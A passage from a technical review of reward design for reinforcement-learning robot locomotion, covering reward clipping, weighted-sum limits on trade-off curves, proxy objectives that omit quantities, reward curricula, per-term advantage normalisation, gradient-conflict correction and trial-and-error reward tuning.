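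Clipping the total reward at zero, as Bohlinger and Peters do, creates a larger flat region. Their positive terms inside the clip can reach 3.05 per step, so reducing the penalties has no effect while they total more than the positive terms. This threshold is lower when the robot tracks badly. With a speed error of 1 m/s and perfect turning, it is 1.09. A robot recovering from a stumble may therefore get no extra reward for recovering gently.

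Clipping can even reverse the purpose of a squared penalty. Suppose every joint's motor command must change by 6 units, which is possible because Bohlinger and Peters allow commands between −10 and 10. Their penalty on changes in command is 3 times the average squared change. Spreading the change over ten steps costs 1.08 per step, while making it in one step costs 108. If the robot tracks perfectly either way and the other penalties are negligible, the ten steps earn these totals, before discounting and without the small constant reward that Bohlinger and Peters add after clipping:

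| | Ten small changes | One jump |
|---|---|---|
| Without clipping | 19.7 | −77.5 |
| With clipping | 19.7 | 27.5 |

The smooth movement would be far better without the clip, but the clip limits the loss from the jump to the reward for a single step, which makes the jump better. A real jump would also raise torque and acceleration for several steps afterwards, so its advantage would be smaller or might disappear.

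Clipping removes an incentive to fall. If every step scored below zero and falling ended the episode, the best policy would be to fall at once. But clipping also removes the effect of the penalties in the situations where they are largest.

### The shape of the trade-off curve

Even smooth, well-scaled terms may not produce a compromise. Suppose a robot has three possible gaits, each scored from 0 to 1 for speed and efficiency:

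| Gait | Speed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Efficient | 0 | 1 |

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines one policy as *dominating* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. None of these gaits dominates another, so all three lie on the trade-off curve. An engineer could reasonably want the balanced gait because it is the only one that is both moderately fast and moderately efficient.

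The balanced gait never maximizes a weighted sum of speed and efficiency. Let the weights on speed and efficiency be a and b, neither of them negative and at least one positive. The fast gait scores a, the efficient gait scores b, and the balanced gait scores 0.45(a + b). The larger of a and b is at least their average, 0.5(a + b), so either the fast gait or the efficient gait always scores higher than the balanced one.

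By the same argument, a compromise is sometimes the best response. If the balanced gait scored 0.6 on both measures, it would earn the highest reward whenever speed had between 40% and 60% of the total weight. This range narrows as the gait's score falls, and shrinks to a single point at 0.5. Below 0.5, the balanced gait is not the best response at any weighting.

All outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means pushing this line outward until it touches the last achievable outcome. That outcome can be where the trade-off curve, or front, bulges outward, but not in a dent. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) states the general result that a weighted sum can find only solutions on the convex hull of the front, which is its outline without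 the dents. The paper combines the terms differently to reach solutions in the dents.

With these gaits, a small change in the weights can switch which gait is best. With 51% of the weight on speed, the best policy uses the fast gait and gets an efficiency score of 0, just as it would if efficiency had no weight. With 49% on speed, the best policy uses the efficient gait and gets a speed score of 0. The robot can therefore ignore efficiency even when efficiency has nearly half the weight.

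*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tests this in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) on small problems with discrete states, where researchers can list the points on the true trade-off curve. The weighted-sum method had difficulty finding solutions in the curve's dents. In one problem, a method that tracks whole sets of outcomes found all but one point on the curve. The curve's shape does not explain all of the difference, because the weighted-sum method also lost some solutions it had found earlier in training, which a perfect optimiser would have kept.

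If only average scores matter, the balanced gait in the three-gait example is not worth having. A robot could use the fast gait on half its runs and the efficient gait on the other half, for an average score of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced gait on both measures. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) makes the general point that mixtures of policies, such as alternating between two from one episode to the next, dominate the concave parts of the curve.

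The mathematics supports this reply as long as policies may act at random. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that weighted sums can then reach every policy on the trade-off curve. It also gives a counterexample for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) uses the same proof to justify weighted sums for simulated robots.

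Being able to reach a mixture with a weighted sum is a weak guarantee, however. When speed and efficiency have equal weights, the half-and-half mixture scores 0.5, as do every other mixture and both extremes. At any other weights, one extreme scores highest. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, in problems that measure long-run average cost, the achievable outcomes form a flat-sided solid, and at least one corner is optimal for any weights. A policy can reach the points along an edge by choosing at random in a single state, but those points never score higher than the best corner. Qiu and colleagues similarly find that weighted sums sometimes give the designer little control over which policy training produces, even when random policies are available.

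A neural network may also be unable to represent the mixture. The proof covers every policy that assigns probabilities to actions based on the current state, but robot policies are usually more restricted. They choose one central action and add bell-shaped noise around it. This noise perturbs a gait but does not easily produce an even choice between two different gaits.

The main objection to mixing is that, in practice, a customer may need both speed and efficiency on the same run, and would then prefer the balanced gait. Suppose the robot delivers parcels. Its battery dies on the way on fast runs, and it arrives too late on efficient ones. Every delivery fails, even though the average speed and average efficiency are both acceptable.

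*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) attributes the disagreement to when the designer judges the outcome. The designer can average the objectives over many runs and judge the averages, judge each run and average the judgements, or judge every step separately. If the judgement is a weighted sum, the same policy is best in all three cases. With any other kind of judgement, the best policies can differ. In the gait example, if an outcome is only as good as its worse score, (1, 0) is worth 0 and (0.45, 0.45) is worth 0.45.

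| Behaviour | Judged on the average of many runs | Judged run by run | Judged step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced gait throughout | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fast and efficient gaits on alternate runs | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both gaits in equal shares within each run | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The physical quantity determines which column applies. Motors warm slowly, so a robot that switches between a hot and a cool gait every few seconds ends up at an intermediate temperature, and mixing the two within a run is harmless. Impacts do not average out. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car collision, where the risk of injury rises steeply with force and many light bumps do not add up to one hard crash. Similarly, one hard landing can break a robot's foot, and soft landings afterward do not repair it.

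Several of these timescales can matter at once. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a work schedule that exposes three employees to a toxic substance. A single high dose, a month's total and long-term exposure each harm health, and the best schedule depends on which of these the planner considers. They argue that existing methods handle one timescale at a time. A walking robot presents the same difficulty, because impacts last milliseconds, heat builds up over minutes and wear builds up over months.

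It is not clear how often robots face a dented trade-off curve. Murillo-González and colleagues consider dents common in problems with complex dynamics or infrequent rewards, and their example is a ground robot that must search an area while staying out of sight. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* instead treats the curve as convex, based on the proof about random policies. For speed and torque, the shape of the curve probably depends on whether the robot can adjust its gait gradually or has to switch between distinct gaits.

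### Quantities the reward leaves out

The simplest reason a policy ignores a quantity is that the reward has no term for it. This is common in published rewards. Sabatini and colleagues use no torque term for the H1 humanoid, and none of their rewards for seven robots penalises how hard a foot lands. The reward Chen and colleagues use to teach their humanoid to walk penalises hard foot accelerations but not torque.

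*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves two theorems about what perfect optimisation does to quantities that an objective omits. The paper describes the world by L attributes, each defined so that more is better. For a robot, these might be tracking accuracy, coolness of the motors and softness of the footfalls. The designer's true utility U depends on all L attributes and rises strictly with each. The robot instead receives a *proxy* objective, which depends on only J < L of the attributes and rises strictly with each of those.

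Two assumptions describe what is physically possible. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value bᵢ, and a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that strictly increases with every attribute. At the limit, where C(s) = 0, lowering any attribute a little makes room to raise any other a little.

**Theorem 1.** If optimising a continuous proxy converges to a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value.

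The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an omitted attribute, such as softness of footfalls, is above its minimum in the state that maximizes the proxy. Lowering it slightly would free some of the budget, which the robot could use to increase an attribute in the proxy, such as tracking accuracy. The proxy would then rise, so the original state could not have been the optimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result need not be a disaster. If the loudest possible footsteps bother nobody, the designer loses nothing. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss becomes serious.

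**Theorem 2.** The following two statements are equivalent:

- For every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, meaning that it is closed and bounded.
- For every level u, every continuous proxy of this kind and every omitted attribute, there is a threshold B such that, if the attribute's lowest possible value is below B, optimisation eventually brings the true utility down to u or lower. (If the proxy keeps fluctuating instead of settling, the utility repeatedly returns to about that level or below.)

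Roughly, compactness means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to ensure compactness, under some further conditions. The ratio of the utility added by each extra unit of an attribute to the share of the budget it uses must keep decreasing and approach zero.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the attributes. No attribute can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The true utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement alone, maximizing it sets those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, which gives a true utility of about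 14.1.

Theorem 1 implies that if a robot's reward contains only tracking accuracy, a perfectly trained policy would run the motors as hot and bring the feet down as hard as the hardware permits. By Theorem 2, if those extremes are bad enough, the robot ends up below any standard the engineer sets, however accurately it follows the speed command.

Real robots behave less extremely. Watanabe and colleagues' aibo was louder when the reward left out noise, and Qian and colleagues' A1 ran hotter when the reward left out heat, but both still walked and did not stamp or strain as hard as their hardware allowed.

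Imperfect training may explain part of the gap, since the proof assumes that the robot takes every gain in the proxy, however small. More importantly, physical quantities do not always compete. Up to a point, stamping harder may help a robot keep its speed, but beyond that it only disturbs the gait. On Olaf, for instance, Müller and colleagues made the footsteps much quieter with little loss of accuracy, contrary to the assumption of a shared budget.

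Whether quantities compete also depends on how the engineer writes the task term. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) trains a legged robot to reach a target by the end of an episode instead of following a commanded speed. According to the paper, a policy rewarded for tracking speed must compromise between the task and the penalties on torque, acceleration and collisions. With the target reward, the robot can reduce those penalties without doing worse at the task, because it can choose any speed and path that get it there in time.

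That change created a new conflict over timing. The robot received the task reward only at the end but incurred penalties throughout, and these were larger while it walked. Because of the discount, postponing the larger penalties increased the return, so the best policy was to wait before setting off. The developers had to add a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

If a quantity omitted from the reward does not compete with the task, the reward does not determine its level. Loud and quiet gaits that track equally well earn the same return, so perfect training could produce either. With any positive weight on a noise penalty, perfect training would produce the quietest of these gaits.

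The theorems don't cover small weights, because they apply only to attributes that the proxy omits entirely. When quantities compete, the effect of a small weight depends on the shape of the trade-off curve. Suppose speed x and efficiency y can take any nonnegative values with x² + y² ≤ 1, and the reward is x + 0.1y. The best policy has x = 0.995 and y = 0.0995. Compared with the best policy under a weight of zero, it is 0.5% slower, but its efficiency rises from zero to about a tenth of the maximum. With the three gaits, the same weight has no effect.

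Theorem 2 also depends on how bad an attribute can get. A robot that shuts down when a motor gets too hot, like the Go2, protects the motor from the most extreme temperatures. This raises the lowest possible value of the omitted attribute and so limits the damage. The robot still stops working when it shuts down, but it does not burn out its motors for slightly better tracking.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest a way to work with an incomplete objective. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the improvement in true utility from increasing it, divided by the amount of the budget that the increase uses. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small improvements in the proxy also improve the true utility. This holds only if the robot sacrifices an omitted attribute only when that helps the proxy. It also holds only near the starting state, so the designer must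 revise the proxy as the world changes. Engineers do something similar when they add a temperature term after a motor overheats, but the procedure works only for quantities that somebody measures.

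## How can training lose a term that the reward does value?

A policy can also ignore a quantity because training went wrong, even when the reward weights are right. Penalties can stop a robot from exploring, random variation in a large reward term can hide the effect of a small term, and the updates for different terms can conflict.

### Penalties that stop exploration

During training, a robot finds better movements through the random noise that its policy adds to each action, but most behaviour terms penalise that noise. In the Go2 reward from Bai and colleagues, for example, one term is −0.02 times the squared change in motor command. Suppose the noise on each of the twelve joints has a standard deviation of 1, in the units of the command, and is independent from one step to the next. The squared change then averages 2 per joint, and the penalty averages

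0.02 × 12 × 2 = 0.48 per step.

The policy can recover this 0.48 immediately by reducing the noise. Walking at the commanded speed would add almost 1.25 for forward tracking, but the robot first has to find a gait, which requires the noise.

The Go2 did learn to walk with this weight, so a penalty of this size doesn't necessarily prevent learning. At ten times the weight, the same noise would incur a penalty of 4.8 per step, almost twice the 2.5 available for perfect tracking. The noise would probably die out before the robot took a useful step, leaving a robot that stands still. Standing avoids most of the penalties, and the tracking term is so flat far from the commanded speed that a small movement adds very little reward. Small changes to the policy then lower the return, even though a large change to a working gait would raise it. Such a policy is a *local optimum*, and it ignores the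 speed error.

A lower weight on behaviour would let the robot explore, but Freitag and colleagues point out that the policy may then ignore the behaviour term. A reward curriculum is meant to avoid this choice by changing the weights during training. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues used an early curriculum in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019). According to Freitag and colleagues, it concentrated on locomotion at first and then increased the weights of the other cost terms on an exponential schedule. Leyendecker, Schmitz and colleagues (2022) trained a robot for assembly work and increased the weights as it improved. Watanabe and colleagues needed a similar method for their quiet robot dog because it sometimes learned to stand still under the full penalties.

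### A two-stage reward curriculum

Freitag and colleagues tested the idea more systematically. They write the reward as

r = (1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

and start with w = 0, so that the robot learns from the task terms alone. In the second stage, w rises gradually to its final value. They added this schedule to two algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and the related TD3, and compared each with the same algorithm trained on the final reward from the start.

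Their preferred rule ends the first stage when the task reward plateaus. The training program averages the task reward over the last 1,000 steps, smooths the result and fits a straight line to its recent history, using a method that gives outliers little influence. The second stage begins once the slope has stayed below 0.001 for ten measurements, if the task reward is also more than 1.5 times what a random policy earned at the start. Without that condition, the flat period before any learning would count as a plateau.

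The exact timing of the switch mattered little. On a subset of five tasks, each trained for two million steps, switching at 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps worked about as well as the plateau rule. Switching at 250,000 steps worked less well, presumably because the robot had not yet learned the task, but it still clearly beat training on the full reward from the start. Freitag and colleagues prefer the plateau rule because two rules with fixed thresholds never triggered on a swimming task. The speed of the transition also mattered little, as jumping immediately to the final weight worked nearly as well as raising it over 200,000 steps.

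SAC and TD3 learn from a store of past steps called a replay buffer. Freitag and colleagues save the task reward and the behaviour reward of each step separately and recompute the total whenever w changes, so experience from the first stage stays useful in the second. A stored step with a task reward of 0.6 and a behaviour reward of −0.8 counts as 0.6 in the first stage. Once w reaches 0.25, it counts as 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.25.

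Freitag and colleagues call this reuse a vital part of the method, but their evidence suggests only that it steadies training. On two tasks, with two training runs each, emptying the buffer at the switch made the reward fluctuate more but led to similar final performance. Because w rises slowly, the emptied buffer soon refills with steps from a policy that still does the task. PPO discards its samples after each round of updates, so engineers who use it can adopt the schedule but not the reuse.

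The table gives the main results, averaged over both algorithms, with three training runs per setting. The control tasks are standard simulated problems such as running, swimming and spinning an object with a finger.

| Tasks | Final w | Measure | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve control tasks | 0.5 | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| | | Full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |
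| Four manipulation tasks (ManiSkill3) | 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| | | Full reward | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Mobile robot | 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |

On the manipulation tasks, the whole gain in full reward comes from one task, in which an arm uses a tool to pull a cube towards itself. Ordinary training scored about zero on this task, while the schedule scored 0.23 with TD3 and 0.29 with SAC. Gains and losses on the other three tasks cancel out. The schedule lowered the full reward by 0.01 to 0.05 for picking up a cube and for pulling it without a tool, so there is no sign on these two tasks that ordinary training missed anything the reward valued.

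On the control tasks, task and behaviour each had half the weight, so the averages imply that the behaviour reward fell from 0.86 to 0.79 under the schedule. The robots used somewhat larger actions but did the task much better, so the total reward rose. The gain was greatest for spinning an object with a finger, where ordinary training never learned the task and scored 0.44 with SAC and 0.46 with TD3, while the schedule scored 0.83 and 0.77. The printed formula for the behaviour term on these tasks cannot exceed zero, so the scores evidently include a constant. If the constant is 1, as in the reward for the mobile robot, a finger that never moves scores 0.5, close to the scores from ordinary training.

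Across all 17 environments and both algorithms, the schedule raised the full reward in 21 of 34 comparisons, lowered it in 10 and left it unchanged to two decimal places in 3. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

The mobile robot had to reach a goal while staying near a planned path, holding a reference speed and avoiding hard acceleration. Freitag and colleagues kept the reward of 10 for reaching the goal outside the schedule. When they included it, the second stage halved it, and SAC did better by collecting the behaviour terms without learning the task. Even with the full 10, the robot has an incentive to delay reaching the goal, because arriving ends the episode and the behaviour terms can add up to 0.75 per step with w at 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.99, arriving one step later lowers the value of the goal reward by at most 0.1. Ordinary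 TD3 did take smaller actions and have slightly longer episodes than TD3 with the schedule, and its average reward was slightly higher, although it reached the goal no more often.

The schedule also failed when the behaviour terms had too much weight. With w at 0.75, success on the manipulation tasks fell to nearly zero with or without the schedule. The first stage is the same whatever the final weight, and with w at 0.25 the scheduled policies succeeded almost every time. So at 0.75 they had almost certainly learned the tasks and then stopped doing them, which poor exploration does not explain. The more likely reason is that abandoning the tasks earned more under the final reward, although the second stage might also have lost a policy that was worth keeping.

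Other evidence on reward curricula is mixed. Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2025) used a three-stage curriculum to train simulated trucks to make driving decisions. According to Freitag and colleagues, they found it largely ineffective. A first stage without penalties may also teach habits that are hard to lose. Mysore and colleagues suspected that their drone policies learned to oscillate early in training and then failed to unlearn the habit. If so, leaving smoothness out of the first stage could make the final policy rougher.

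Engineers can also help a robot explore without changing the reward. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes a way to choose the situations in which a simulated robot starts practising. For assembly tasks, success earns 100, and the penalties on action size, change in action and joint speed have weights of 0.0001 or less. Some episodes begin with the part almost in place, so the robot sometimes succeeds by chance. The training program records how often the robot succeeds from each start and favours starts with a moderate success rate. With the settings for a walking robot, it would choose a start with a 66% success rate about 30 times as often as one with a 5% success rate.

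In simulations of an arm screwing a nut onto a bolt, with about a million copies running in parallel, this method reached 70% success, compared with 6% when all starts were equally likely. In a simpler insertion task, the robot never succeeded if training left out the starts near the goal. The choice of starts can therefore improve poor exploration, but these experiments did not vary the penalties, so they don't show how well changing the starts works when large penalties cause the poor exploration.

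### Small terms lost in noise

A robot can explore freely and still learn almost nothing about a small reward term, because the advantage also varies for unrelated reasons. Suppose a reward has a tracking term and a term for soft footfalls. After weighting, their advantages are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. Independent variances add, so the variance of the total is

1² + 0.05² = 1.0025,

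and the footfall term supplies 0.25% of it.

Suppose next that landing the foot slightly more softly raises the footfall advantage by a tenth of its standard deviation, or 0.005, and that lengthening the stride slightly raises the tracking advantage by a tenth of its own, or 0.1. The training program must estimate both effects from total advantages that vary by about 1. With N independent samples, the standard error of each estimate is about 1/√N. For each effect to be twice its standard error, the program needs 400 samples for the stride and 160,000 for the landing. The landing's effect is 20 times smaller, so estimating it with the same relative precision takes 400 times as many samples.

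Robot training collects samples on that scale. Sabatini and colleagues gather 196,608 steps in each round, 24 from each of 8,192 simulated robots, which would be just enough if every step were independent. But consecutive steps of one robot are very similar. If each robot contributed only one independent sample per round, the standard error would be 0.011, more than twice the effect of a softer landing. The noise in a single round could therefore hide a term this small.

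The noise makes learning slower and more erratic but does not bias it. On average, each update still moves the policy towards softer landings with the relative weight the designer chose, and over hundreds of rounds the errors partly cancel. The small term may also gain influence later, because once the robot tracks speed well, the tracking advantage varies less. If its standard deviation falls to 0.1, the footfall term supplies 20% of the variance instead of 0.25%. This would explain Morgenstein's experience that small smoothness penalties take effect late, and it supports his advice to keep training after the reward curve looks flat.

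### Normalising each term separately

Most PPO programs standardise the total advantage by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. This changes the overall scale but leaves the footfall term at 0.25% of the variance. Standardising each term's advantage before adding them together would instead make tracking and footfalls each contribute half of the variance.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested separate standardisation on language models and compared it with GRPO, a training algorithm that has no critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, adds up the rewards of each answer and standardises the totals within that group. Suppose there are two answers, each given two rewards that are either 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better answer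 now satisfies both criteria. Standardising each reward before adding them gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so satisfying both criteria counts for more than satisfying one. GDPO then standardises the sum over the whole batch, to stop the advantages growing with the number of rewards.

When a small model had to call software tools, GDPO raised its average accuracy over five runs from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. On competition mathematics problems, it raised another small model's accuracy from 23.1% to 29.4%, and fewer of that model's answers exceeded a length limit.

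These gains may not carry over to robots. GRPO gives different reward totals the same advantage because it divides by the standard deviation of only a few answers. PPO divides by one standard deviation for a batch that can contain nearly 200,000 steps, so an action with twice the benefit still gets twice the advantage.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, describe a case closer to the footfall example. They trained language models on two rewards, one for answers that agreed with the model's other answers and one for confidence. When they added the rewards before standardising, the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much influence on the update, and the models became less accurate. Standardising each reward separately corrected the imbalance, but training still deteriorated after about 240 steps until they added another penalty.

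The main objection to separate standardisation is that it cancels the designer's weights. Multiplying a torque term by a million also multiplies its standard deviation by a million, so the standardised advantage does not change. This would protect a robot from torque recorded in the wrong unit, but a deliberately chosen weight would also have no effect. For this reason, Munn and colleagues' version of PPO instead divides every term by the standard deviation of the sum, which preserves the ratios between terms but leaves a small term small.

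Liu and colleagues instead apply the weights after standardising:

A = w₁ × A₁/σ₁ + w₂ × A₂/σ₂

Here A₁ and A₂ are the centred advantages of the two terms, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. The designer can now decide how much each term contributes to the update, but can no longer work out from the weights how much extra torque a given gain in accuracy will offset. Suppose the standard deviations for tracking and torque are 0.2 and 0.01 early in training. With equal weights, one unit of torque reward counts as much as 20 units of tracking reward. If the standard deviations later fall to 0.1 and 0.002, it counts as much as 50 units. The more consistently the robot controls its torque, the more the remaining variation counts, even if most of it is noise.

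Weights applied afterwards may also have little effect. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on answer length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of overlong answers barely changed, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to a difference in difficulty, since the models learned to keep answers short within about 100 training steps but took much longer to improve their accuracy.

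Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that none of his four versions of separate standardisation did better than standardising the total. He trained a language model to answer questions by searching for information, and rewarded accuracy, support from the sources it found, low cost, little repetition and few unnecessary actions. He developed his method independently of GDPO, but the central idea is the same. The evidence is thin because Verma gives few measurements and one run ran out of memory.

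Verma blames the correlation between the rewards. A thorough search tends to produce a more accurate answer but also costs more, so the rewards for accuracy and low cost partly cancel. He also says that the other rewards diluted the signal for accuracy. With five independent and equally weighted rewards, accuracy would supply only 20% of the variance, however important it was.

The same difficulties could arise in a robot's reward, although none of these experiments involved a robot. If the fourteen terms of the Go2 reward were independent, standardising each one separately and weighting them equally would give the two tracking terms 14% of the variance. But several of the penalties overlap. If the two penalties on changes in motor command and those on torque, power and acceleration were perfectly correlated, their five standard deviations would add up to 5 and their combined variance would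 be 25, compared with 2 for two independent tracking terms. An engineer could correct this with new weights, but would have to choose all of them again.

Rescaling by observed size is also used when training one policy for several tasks. *ARS* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2025) adjusts each task's reward according to its history, so that no task dominates. This balances whole tasks, not the physical quantities within one reward.

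### Gradients that conflict

Each reward term has a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to raise that term's return fastest. Ordinary PPO follows the sum of these gradients without computing them separately. Two gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90°, meaning that a small step along one lowers the return from the other.

Munn and colleagues developed a version of PPO, called GCR-PPO, that computes the gradients separately. Its critic has one output for each reward term, so the training program can calculate one advantage for speed tracking, another for torque, and so on. Each advantage produces its own gradient. If the gradient b of a behaviour term conflicts with the gradient t of a task term, the program removes the part of b that points against t:

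b ← b − (b·t / ‖t‖²) t

Here b·t is the inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict, and ‖t‖ is the length of t. The correction makes b perpendicular to t and leaves t unchanged. If two task terms or two behaviour terms conflict, neither has priority, so the program corrects both in the same way. It then adds up all the gradients. This resembles an older technique in robot control, which allows a low-priority movement, such as a change of posture, only if it does not disturb a high-priority one, such as balance.

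A policy with two parameters shows how this can help. One parameter sets the length of the robot's stride, and the other sets how smoothly its joints move and has no effect on speed. Suppose the robot is almost standing still, where a longer stride improves tracking only a little and a shorter one reduces the penalties a lot. Let t be (0.2, 0) and b be (−0.5, 0.3). Their sum is (−0.3, 0.3), so ordinary PPO shortens the stride. The correction changes b to (0, 0.3), which makes the sum (0.2, 0.3). The robot now lengthens its stride and moves more smoothly, which could get it out of the local optimum.

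The same correction does harm once the robot walks well. Suppose the stride has reached the length at which the gain in tracking from a longer stride equals the extra torque penalty. Then t might be (0.4, 0) and b (−0.4, 0). Their sum is zero, so ordinary PPO stays at this stride, which is the best one under the reward. GCR-PPO removes b completely and follows t, so stride length and torque keep increasing until a longer stride no longer improves tracking. If training went on long enough with exact gradients, the torque penalty would affect only choices that made no difference to tracking, whatever its weight.

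GCR-PPO therefore protects task terms from behaviour terms, but an engineer whose robot ignores torque needs the opposite. Giving all the terms equal priority would not restore the designer's weights either. When two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the corrections remove both entirely, even if one is much longer than the other. Training could then stop at any compromise between speed and torque, including ones that the weights do not favour. In practice, noisy gradients would make both effects less clear-cut.

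Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with ordinary PPO on 13 walking, flying and manipulation tasks from IsaacLab, NVIDIA's simulation software for robot learning. They trained each method ten times per task. GCR-PPO raised the total reward on ten of the tasks, and the average gain was 4.6%. The gains were larger on tasks with more conflicting pairs of terms, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

Two of the 13 tasks account for most of the average gain. The gain was 19.2% on a simulated humanoid and 34.2% on Digit, a humanoid that has to walk and use its arms at once. Digit had about 31 conflicting pairs of terms on average, far more than any other task. The average gain on the other eleven tasks was 0.6%. Munn and colleagues report statistically significant gains on four tasks and a significant loss on one, walking over rough ground with a Go2, where the reward fell by 1.4%. With 13 tests, one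 or two such results could easily be chance. Only the gain on the simulated humanoid remains significant after a standard correction for the number of tests.

These results do not show whether torque or smoothness got worse, because Munn and colleagues report only the total reward for each task, without separate figures for torque, acceleration or changes in motor command. If the tracking reward rises by 3 and the torque penalty by 1, the total still improves by 2. The way the method works gives some reason to expect this trade-off, and anyone using it to reduce wear would need to measure torque directly.

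The separate critic outputs alone do not fully explain the gains. When Munn and colleagues used them without correcting the gradients, the average gain on the 13 tasks was 2.1%. Correcting the gradients without giving the task priority produced a gain of 4.8%, slightly more than the full method, so the priority rule did not raise the total reward on these tasks.

Priority made a large difference on two harder problems, humanoid running and whole-body throwing, to which Munn and colleagues added objectives such as keeping hip height or energy use within a given range. The total reward for running was 79.7% higher than under ordinary PPO with priority and 30.5% higher without it. For throwing, the total reward was 2.6% higher with priority and 65.0% lower without it. Munn and colleagues suggest that the gain in running was so large partly because the problem was new, whereas the IsaacLab tasks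 had been tuned for PPO over years.

Munn and colleagues describe the objectives added for throwing, including energy use, as task objectives, so energy use had the same priority as the throw itself. An engineer could similarly move a torque penalty from the behaviour group to the task group, and GCR-PPO would then no longer prioritise speed tracking over it. But the torque penalty could then again discourage the robot from exploring early in training.

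The method also slows training, because the number of possible conflicts grows with the square of the number of terms. In the worst case, training took 54% longer, about 47 extra minutes. Results also varied more between training runs. On Digit, the standard deviation of the final reward rose from 3.8 to 11.4, so an engineer would need several runs to be reasonably sure of a good policy.

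## How are weights set by hand, and how good is the result?

Every training method requires someone to choose the weights. Most people do this by trial and error. They train a policy, watch what it does, change a weight and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

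### Trial and error

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, design a reward in a one-hour session. The task was to keep an agent fed for as many of 200 steps as possible in a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

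Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task when the food and water were in opposite corners. One of them reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, that being hungry and thirsty was worst, and that quenching thirst mattered more than eating:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | −0.35 |
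| Fed, not thirsty | 1.0 |

With these rewards, the best policy is to drink forever and never eat, even though their ranking looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids. On a lucky trip, the agent walks to the food without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps and walks back thirsty. Before discounting, it collects 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1.0 − 9 × 1.0 = 3.7. If it stays at the water for the same 28 steps, it collects 28 × 0.3 = 8.4.

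Most participants (83%) ranked the states by how good each one was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Robot designers can make the same mistake, as with the legged robot whose best policy was to wait before setting off.

A reward can also work in one training set-up and fail in another, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a basic algorithm, Q-learning, did the task with each, then ranked them again after changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For 107 rewards that participants had written, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, with the highest between PPO and A2C, a related method.

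With one of these rewards, the algorithm DDQN kept the agent fed for an average of 46 steps per episode, and A2C for almost none. Booth and colleagues had picked this reward because the difference was large, and in 30 new runs the gap narrowed to about 28 steps against 3. Chance probably also lowered the rank correlations, since each score was an average of only ten runs.

Participants also overfitted their rewards. Booth and colleagues examined the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had passed over a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "better" was low, at about four more fed steps per episode.

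These percentages come from one grid with four numbers to choose, so they may not apply to robots. A robot's reward has more weights, which makes them harder to choose by trial and error. Trying every combination of just three values for each of the fourteen weights in the Go2 reward would take 4.8 million training runs.

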